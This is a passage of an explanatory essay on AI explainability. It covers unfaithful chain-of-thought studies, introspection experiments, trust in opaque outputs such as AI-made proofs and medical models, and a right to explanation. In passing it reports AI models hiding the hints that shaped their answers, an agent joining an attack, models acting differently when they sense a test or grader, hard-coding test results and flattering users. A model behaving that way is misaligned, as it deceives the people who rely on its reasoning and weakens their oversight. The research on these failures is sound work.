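Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the causes of their behaviour often judge which causes would be plausible, using theories that anyone in their culture might hold, rather than looking inwards. These reports are accurate only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper "mixed", because it is perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies but no experimental programme had continued its work.

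Haiku's explanation of its addition closely resembles people's explanations of themselves. Both are plausible accounts drawn from general knowledge, and both are true if the general theory happens to fit. But Haiku applied a theory about people to a network that adds differently, so its explanation was less likely to be right than a person's.

The parallel is weaker for a chain of thought. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained themselves after they had acted, whereas a model writes its chain first and reads it while producing the answer. The chain can therefore help cause the answer, and it can be a rationalisation at the same time, as another of Haiku's sums shows. The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by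 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's number, Haiku's working consistently ended at the new number. With an easier problem, the square root of 64, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

### Hints that change the answer

Few people can trace a model's computation like this, but there is an easier test. Researchers plant a hint, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 models whose weights are public.

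Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain relied on the hint openly. One hint only reordered the options, so there was no text to acknowledge. The rates for the others were:

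| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning most often acknowledged hints that looked like cheating, and least often those that most resembled ordinary conversation. If the parent had mentioned that an astronomer friend favours binoculars, that could well have changed the advice without appearing in the reasoning.

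Rates for individual models ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict them well. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed in between. The judging method matters a great deal. A second method, which first searched the chains for phrases such as "the professor believes", passed 97.3 per cent of the chains with the professor hint, while the judge passed 53.9 per cent. Many chains evidently mention the professor without making clear that his opinion decided the answer.

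Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately for words connected with the hints. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the chains contained such words, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI has released publicly, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young reads this as suppression. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked only for a choice of option, and a short answer leaves out most things. But Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did not know what had influenced them, whereas these models had often written it down a moment earlier. People who see only the final answer, as many chatbot users do, miss much of what the system has written.

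*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable if the steps in the chain did lead to the answer. The resampling experiments found that a hint can nudge a model towards some steps, so each step may be a real cause of the answer even though the chain leaves out why the model took it. Such a chain is incomplete, like an honest account of a decision by someone who forgets that a friend suggested it. The parent who wants to know whether the astronomer friend mattered will still be misled by it.

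The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models answering naturally worded questions sometimes had consistent biases that their reasoning never mentioned, and sometimes used plainly illogical steps to get through a problem. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had these faults. We also can't assume that chains of thought will improve. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less useful for monitoring than those of its previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

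### What silence is worth

Suppose the parent did mention the astronomer friend and can read the chatbot's chain of thought, but the friend does not appear in it. How much should this reassure the parent that mentioning the friend did not affect the answer?

Say that before reading the chain, the parent thinks it equally likely that the friend influenced the answer or did not. Assume that an influenced model mentions the cue 25 per cent of the time, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that an uninfluenced model never does. Now imagine 200 such conversations. In 100 of them the friend influenced the answer, and 25 of those chains mention the friend, which leaves 75 silent ones. The other 100 are all silent. So 75 of the 175 silent chains come from influenced answers, or about 43 per cent. Silence has lowered the probability only from 50 to 43 per cent. In general, with a prior probability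 p and a rate of mention m,

probability of influence after silence = p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

With p at 0.5, the published rates give these results:

| Model and test | Rate of mention | Probability of influence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Chen and colleagues | 25% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues | 39% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Young | 74.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Young | 89.9% | 9% |

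Silence from the last model would be some evidence that it had not used the hint. But the two rows for DeepSeek-R1 show that the acknowledgement rate depends heavily on the test, and it can also vary with the kind of cue. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. At a rate of 2 per cent, silence lowers the probability that the model used the hint only from 50 to 49.5 per cent. A reader who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers, which never contained the telltale words, learns nothing from silence.

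The assumption that an uninfluenced model never mentions the cue is too generous. A model may write that the friend favours binoculars and then decide for itself. If uninfluenced models mention the cue 10 per cent of the time, silence lowers the probability only to 45 per cent, and a mention raises it to 71 per cent rather than to certainty. (A chain that says the friend's opinion settled the matter is stronger evidence than a bare mention.)

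Repeating the question may not help much either, because a mention rate of 25 per cent could mean that a model always mentions some cues and never mentions others. In that case, ten chains of thought that omit the cue are no more evidence than one, and the probability that the model used it stays at 43 per cent. If each omission were independent of the others, ten in a row would lower that probability from 50 to about 5 per cent.

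### Reports on internal states

A reader can compare a chain of thought with the answer it led to, but a report such as "I was thinking of the eyepiece" concerns something the reader cannot see. Researchers disagree about what would make such a report *introspective*. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only that the report give insight into the model's workings, based on what is happening inside the model at the time. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, requiring the process behind the report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less.

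Researchers tested whether models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. A model could infer that its temperature is high from a wild sentence it has just written, but any reader could infer the same. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

Lindsey's experiments, first published in 2025, avoid this problem by making a change that no one could detect by reading the text. He recorded Claude's activations while it responded to a prompt about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents "dust". He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, added those numbers to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a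 success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and it never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they had not simply made it agreeable. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, which is closer to how a user would ask. Its answers then suggested awareness of the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

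Another of his experiments concerned intention. He made the model's reply consist of the word "bread", which did not fit the conversation, and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if he had injected the "bread" concept into its activations just before the word. The model's claim therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which makes it better grounded than Haiku's account of its addition. This suggests that when the parent asks the chatbot which item "it" referred to, the reply could have some basis in the earlier computation. But nobody tested that kind of question, and the experiment also shows that a model can mistakenly claim an intention that someone else planted.

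*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) later repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two very large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen noticed an injection in 53.9 per cent of the coherent trials and Llama in 31.7 per cent, and neither gave a false alarm in the trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 12.9 per cent. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is odd and then guess what it is, which Lederman and Mahowald compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. Some of the reported detections are also doubtful, because at one of the best settings Qwen under injection reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

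Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt even that the model detects the injection itself. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct yes cannot show which of them the model picked up. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing injected. Four models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They could not test Lindsey's own models, which are not available outside Anthropic. Their result supports reading these reports as a response to something real, such as an unusual state, but not as evidence that the model recognised an injection.

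Training can improve self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents with randomly chosen priorities. Because the priorities were random, the models could not use common sense to guess them, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects could when explaining their own behavior. The models were moderately accurate when asked how much weight they gave to each consideration. After the researchers trained them to report accurately on half of the agents, their reports on the other half improved. Singh and colleagues note that the models may be recalling stored facts about their habits rather than observing a decision as they make it. Stored facts would be good enough for someone who wants to know which considerations usually count.

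Training has also improved the detection of injections. In one result that Singh and colleagues cite, detection reached 95.5 per cent with no false alarms, though the training may only have taught the model a trick specific to that test. The wider evidence is mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

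### Turning an explanation into a prediction

An explanation given afterwards deserves about as much weight as a guess by a well-read outsider. The parent can test it by showing the conversation to a different chatbot and asking why the first one recommended binoculars. If the second also mentions patience, the first could have given that reason without inside knowledge. The remark about ten-year-olds may still be true and useful as advice, even if it played no part in producing the recommendation.

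Admissions in a chain of thought, particularly unflattering ones, deserve more weight than omissions. The OpenAI agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face justified doing so by pointing to what its peers were doing, which is not the sort of reason people invent to look good. An omission is informative only if someone has measured how often that model mentions that kind of cue and found the rate to be high. If the cue is in the prompt, one can delete it and run the question again instead of relying on the chain.

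Most explanations can be turned into testable predictions. *Position* (2026) distinguishes self-descriptions that state a general property, such as "I am helpful", from counterfactual ones, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one". The counterfactual kind is easier to test because it makes a specific claim that can turn out false. So the parent can ask the chatbot what it would recommend for an unusually patient ten-year-old. If it says a telescope, the parent can put that question to it in fifty new conversations, where it can't see its prediction. If it recommends binoculars 12 times, against 34 for an ordinary ten-year-old, the remark about patience was right about the model's behaviour, though the model may have inferred this as an outsider would. If it recommends them 33 times, the remark was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

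Passing this test would be a reason to believe what the chatbot says about patience. It would be a much weaker reason to believe what it says about price, because *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that leading models have some special access to their own dispositions, but that their skill at using it did not transfer easily between tasks.

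## Relying on an output without knowing how it was produced

The parent has spent a long time trying to find out why the chatbot recommended binoculars. Before the parent buys them, it matters more whether they are right for this child, which is a separate question. OpenAI could explain roughly why its April 2025 update praised users' plans, but the explanation gave nobody a reason to believe the praise. Most people don't know how a pocket calculator finds a square root, but they are right to trust it. A person is *justified* in accepting an output when they have good enough grounds for thinking it true or sound, and those grounds may have nothing to do with how it was produced.

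### Ideas that someone else has to prove

Philosophers of science separate the *context of discovery*, where someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, where people test it. A chemist can get an idea from a dream and test it without examining the dream. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this distinction to neural networks. If scientists treat a network's output as a finding, its justification depends on the network's internal logic, which nobody can evaluate, so opacity is a problem. If they use the output only to decide where to look, and establish the result by other means, he thinks opacity does no harm.

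One of his examples is from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its *signature*, a whole number calculated by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They then measured how much each input affected the network's error, and three stood out. They combined these three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured a formula linking it to the signature. Their first formula had counterexamples, so they corrected it and proved the new version. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

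The false start supports Duede's argument. The network's accuracy was a good reason to look for a connection, but a poor reason to believe any particular formula. The parent could likewise treat the chatbot's suggestion of binoculars as a reason to take the child to an astronomy club to try both. If the child loves the binoculars, it no longer matters for the purchase whether the chatbot was repeating a tip.

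Relying on an output without knowing how it was produced only works when there is another way to establish the result. Duede mentions protein structure prediction as a case in which scientists treat the network's outputs as findings.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians demand more than a good record of correct answers. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. The proof is too long for a person to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians now knew the theorem the way they would know the result of an experiment, because they were depending on computer programs to be reliable.

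In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Duede and Davey follow the philosopher Tyler Burge in rejecting this. A mathematician who uses a result she remembers proving does not have to test her memory first, and her proof contains no claims about her memory. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done themselves, and they could in principle say at any moment which case it was checking and how. The program therefore extended their own reasoning, and their knowledge remained *a priori*, meaning it rested on reasoning alone. The result could still be wrong if the computer had malfunctioned, just as memory can fail.

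Suppose a neural network sorts maps into those that four colours can fill and those they cannot. It has never made a mistake, and it puts all 1,834 cases in the first group. Nobody knows what procedure it follows, so we cannot say that it has done our reasoning for us. Burge imagined a genius whose explanations no one can follow. Duede and Davey accept that a long run of correct answers gives us some reason to believe the genius's next one, but they deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge.

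A calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose the network made no mistakes on 10,000 test maps. By a standard approximation, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of tests, here 0.0003, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it were that high, the chance of at least one mistake among the 1,834 cases would be

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1834 ≈ 0.42

One wrong case would be enough to ruin the proof.

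Duede and Davey suggest attaching a proof-checker to the opaque system. The system writes a proof in a strict format, and a program whose rules people understand checks each step. We can then know the theorem a priori even though nobody understands how the system found the proof, and even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that "many" of the proofs also existed in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate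 at 42 per cent in *On mass-produced math*.

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of interest have real part 1/2. The manuscript makes the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8. It is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the theorem's statement in Lean takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the zeta function. A specialist who wants to know whether the result is true can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

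Mathematicians have also read this proof. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques it uses, called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A second manuscript proves the weaker limit of 11/12. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Dunn said in late October that he believed the second manuscript was correct, while he and others continued to review it.

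Readers of the results without certificates are in a weaker position. OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error in one had also affected two related papers, and revised 14 others. Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only errors found within a day, so they are weak evidence of how many remain.

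OpenAI's own confidence in an output is not a reliable guide to whether it is correct. In February its model attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts then judged one of the proofs wrong although OpenAI had been confident in it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. At least five of the others were probably right.

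### What a certificate leaves open

A Lean certificate shows that the theorem written in Lean is true, but not that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of the true statement that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the certificate might have thought it confirmed the faulty proof.

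They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five, so it proves less. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

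Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation would have to do. This result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent a specialist from working out what nine lines mean. But it means that someone has to interpret the formal statement and decide whether it matches the question mathematicians were asking. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched for the collection as a whole.

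Even a correct proof may leave mathematicians without the understanding they wanted. The October results included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which the number theorist Dongryul Kim says has simplified his work. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it. His colleague Ana Caraiani, of Imperial College London, said that in mathematics, knowing why something is true matters as much as knowing that it is true. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. 72news.ru reports that researchers have verified it but does not name them or explain what they checked.

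Outsiders can check even less when a company withholds the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147 pages while five physicists decide what to do with them. For now, everyone else has only OpenAI's claim to go on, and the February episode shows that its claims can be mistaken.

We can check some other outputs on their own too, by putting a proposed solution back into an equation or running a program to see what it does. These checks are reliable only for the cases they cover, as shown by the model that hard-coded the expected test results. Many outputs that people most want to rely on, such as a diagnosis, come with nothing comparable to a proof.

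### Reliable processes

A patient who gets a diagnosis from a program may not find out for months whether it was right. What the doctor has is a record of how often the program was right about other patients. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended relying on such records under the name *computational reliabilism*. They started from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs most of the time, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In their version, someone is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable. They named four sources of evidence for reliability:

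- checks that the program does its calculation properly and that its results agree with measurements
- tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and failed uses
- the knowledge of experts in the subject

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments without knowing how they work. His examples included aspirin and lithium, which steadies people's moods although doctors still don't agree on how. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also led doctors to use some that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London therefore thought it was a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. He argued that hospitals should instead ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate at a specified task.

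### The asthma rule

A case from the 1990s challenges both arguments. Researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in 2015. The best program was a neural network, which scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The score is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

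Another program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they decided against using it on patients because they worried that it had other errors they had not noticed.

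A network's predictions can be accurate for patients who received the usual treatment and still mislead a hospital that uses them to decide who should receive it. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and 5 of these die after intensive care. Of the other 900, 108 die, or 12 per cent. The network predicts a risk of death of 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 12 per cent for the rest, and the next 1,000 patients die at exactly these rates. The hospital then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 per cent, which means all the patients with asthma. If 25 of every 100 patients with asthma would die without intensive care, the policy causes 20 more deaths among the next 100.

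London can reply that nobody had tested the network on that task. A trial in which doctors followed its advice would have revealed the problem, which is why he insists on validation for a specified use. This defence is fair, but patients would have died in that trial, and a readable rule exposed the danger without harming anyone. His comparison with aspirin also works less well here, because researchers had tested aspirin on people, whereas the network had learned only from records of what other doctors did.

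Computational reliabilism does a little better because it counts expert knowledge as evidence. Any doctor who knew of the asthma rule would have objected to it, but the network did not display its rules. Using the parent's method, someone could have taken a patient's record, changed only the entry for asthma and watched the predicted risk fall. This is easy to do one fact at a time with several dozen facts about each patient, but a dangerous pattern may depend on two or three facts together, and there are hundreds of pairs. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues instead used a model that adds up separate curves for each fact and some pairs, so that doctors can look at every curve. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods on the same problem.

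### Opacity or a weak link

The philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argues that when a model fails to help us understand something, the reason is usually that we lack evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, and rarely that the model is opaque. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help us understand the disease because doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. She contrasts this with a network that was said to tell people's sexual orientation from their faces. Its creators suggested a biological explanation, but little independent evidence supported it, and the network may have picked up on grooming or the style of the photographs.

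The asthma rule supports her argument. The program that revealed the rule was fully transparent, but a reader who did not know that treatment had affected the death rate among asthma patients would have drawn a false conclusion about asthma.

Sullivan's skin-cancer example is less secure. The developers of one such network later noticed that it was more likely to call a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Good evidence linking moles to cancer does not show that a given network uses that link. To find out, we have to investigate the network. Sullivan's view also fits empirical subjects better than mathematics. If Kim is right about the Hodge proof, people do not understand it even though it involves no uncertain link to the world.

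### When a track record stops being evidence

A track record is evidence about the next case only if that case resembles the earlier ones. The asthma example shows that using a prediction can change the conditions that made it accurate. Conditions can also change because a hospital buys a new scanner or the makers replace the model overnight. People who had found ChatGPT's judgement sound for a year had little reason to trust it on the weekend of the flattering update, and nothing on the screen indicated that anything had changed.

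Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how a program does on rare cases. If a program diagnoses 10,000 patients and misses all 50 who have an uncommon disease, its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A patient with unusual symptoms should therefore ask how the program did on similar patients, though for rare conditions there may be too few of them to tell. If there were 20 and the program got all of them right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, by the approximation used for the maps above.

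The published record can also be selective. OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave the model, so someone who read only the published proofs would overestimate how often the model succeeds.

The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it is being tested. The unspoken "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's activations during safety tests point to this risk, as does the Hugging Face agents' attention to what a grader would notice. More tests of the same kind add little, because they show only how the system behaves when tested, and the user wants to know how it behaves the rest of the time. A record of ordinary use avoids this problem, provided the system cannot tell that it is being recorded. So does checking the output itself, since whether a proof is valid does not depend on what the system was doing when it wrote it.

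### Users' judgement

Another response is to rely on the people who use the system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people with good character, experience and a basic knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. They write mainly about the military, but mean the argument to apply to medicine and other fields. In one of their examples, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but an operator checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software were controlling a weapon by itself, people might not be able to stop it in time.

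In their view, seeing a situation rightly is a skill that no set of rules can capture. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss the reasons for not attacking him. They also treat judgement as a limited resource, so an organisation should not exhaust its staff by asking them to review everything. They argue that if rules could capture such skills, someone would probably have programmed them into the machines already. This argument is weak, since people often take decades to write down what experts know.

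The operator's judgement worked because the video allowed an independent check. Similarly, a doctor who heard that a patient with asthma was at low risk would hesitate because she has seen such patients deteriorate. But her intuition comes from experience with known outcomes, and someone who has never learned how their earlier decisions turned out may be just as confident without being as reliable. Wood and Rebera also acknowledge that people tend to defer to machines, and that in some work, such as high-frequency trading, nobody is fast enough to intervene.

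### Advice given once

No program can verify that binoculars are the right present, and the chatbot has no track record of advising this family. Nobody records whether other ten-year-olds enjoyed the presents it recommended. Asking it the question fifty times showed only how consistent its advice was.

The parent can still break the advice into parts and check some of them. It is easy to look up whether ordinary binoculars show Jupiter's moons, what they cost and whether the local library lends telescopes. An astronomy club could confirm or dispute, from experience, the claim that ten-year-olds tend to lose patience. The parent can judge better than the chatbot or its makers whether this particular child would lose patience.

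After that, whether to rely on the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the binoculars disappoint, the family can return them or use them for birdwatching, so the parent can reasonably act on advice that remains partly unexplained and unchecked. If the chatbot had advised stopping one of the child's medicines, the same evidence would be far too little, and the parent should use the answer only as a question to ask a pharmacist.

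## What is owed to people affected by unexplained decisions

The parent was free to ignore the chatbot, but people often cannot ignore a system's output because someone else acts on it. Suppose Marta, who sells flowers in Lisbon, applies for a loan of €8,000 to replace her van. Her bank runs every application through a neural network bought from another company. The network estimates that she has a 14 per cent chance of failing to repay. The bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent, and no employee looks at her case. When Marta asks why she was refused, the bank asks the company that made the network, but the company cannot say what in her application led to the estimate.

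Suppose also that the estimate is accurate, meaning that 14 out of every 100 applicants with this score would fail to repay. That gives the bank a good reason to rely on the network. But the other 86 would repay, and Marta may be one of them. She has just won a contract to supply a hotel. Without a reason for the refusal, she does not know whether mentioning it would help. She also cannot tell whether the bank has a wrong figure for her debts, or whether the network counted something against her that the law forbids it to consider, so she has nothing specific to contest.

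### A harm apart from error and unfairness

Marta may also keep wondering what she did wrong. *Hidden risks* (2025), by Andrew Rebera and colleagues, calls this kind of trouble *hermeneutic harm*, which occurs when people cannot make sense of, or come to terms with, unexpected, unwelcome or harmful events in their lives. It can occur together with error and unfairness, but each can occur without the others.

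| What happened | Error | Unfairness | Hermeneutic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank confused Marta's debts with another customer's, and admits it | Yes | No | Little, since she knows what went wrong |
| The bank openly refuses everyone from her part of the city | No | Yes | Little, since she understands it all too well |
| The score is accurate and the bank treats everyone alike, but nobody can tell her why she scored badly | No | No | Possibly a good deal |

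Rebera and his co-authors argue that AI makes this harm more likely even without flawed design, biased training data or misuse. They also think it would persist even if researchers solved every problem of opacity. Suppose researchers traced the network and found that Marta's score was high because she had changed her phone number twice in a year, and people who do that repay less often. She would have a complete explanation, but might still find it absurd to lose the van over a phone number. Examples can show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. For Marta the harm may be a few bad evenings, but it could last for years in someone whose father died after a program advised a hospital to send him home.

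### The case for a right

An explanation would help Marta, but it takes a further argument to show that the bank owes her one. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from an interest she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This is the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. In outline, her argument runs:

1. People have a right when limiting what decision-makers may do is necessary to protect an important, widely shared interest from a standing threat, and the cost is tolerable.
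2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest, particularly in institutions that have power over people and that they cannot simply leave.
3. Opaque decisions threaten it, and explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. The cost of giving explanations is tolerable.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

She means explanations that refer to rules, which can be causal or normative. Marta might learn from a causal explanation that her debt payments take up 46 per cent of her income and the bank's limit is 40. She could then pay off a debt. A normative explanation would give her the justification for the limit, for instance that people above it often fall behind with their rent. She could reply that florists earn little in winter and that the bank should look at the whole year.

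A critic can reply that the bank has no such rule to report. It uses a network because nobody knew in advance which combinations of facts predict repayment. The bank might make more mistakes if it switched to simple rules, and if it kept the network but told applicants about a simple rule, the explanation would be false. *No right to an explanation* responds to the right's defenders and denies that the right exists in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions.

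The burden of requiring a readable model depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose. If a bank can find a readable model about as accurate as its network, as the pneumonia researchers did, it has little excuse for using one it cannot explain. But suppose the readable model wrongly refused 60 of every 1,000 people who would have repaid, and the network only 45. Then 15 more of every 1,000 would be refused loans so that everyone could have reasons. Vredenburgh's fourth step requires that this harm be tolerable, and it would fall on applicants like Marta.

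### Getting the same results without interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned the demand for interpretability. She argued that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a result or avoiding discrimination. In her view, we should name that aim and look for whatever achieves it, because treating interpretability as the goal makes us overlook other solutions.

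*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to help decide who must post bail. Without examining how the program worked, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as likely to be arrested again nearly twice as often as it did white arrestees. The paper adds that this disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates in the two groups and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. People still have to decide which kind of equality matters.

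A bank would find such a check harder, because it learns whether borrowers repay but never whether the people it refused, such as Marta, would have repaid. It could fill this gap by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 200 people with Marta's score and 28 failed to repay, the estimate of 14 per cent would look sound.

The bank can also give Marta something to act on without interpreting the network, by rerunning her application with altered entries. The results might look like this:

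| Change to Marta's application | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Refuse |
| Monthly debt payments €150 lower | 9% | Lend |
| Two more years at the same address | 12% | Refuse |
| Yearly income €3,000 higher | 11% | Refuse |
| Both the longer stay and the higher income | 9% | Lend |

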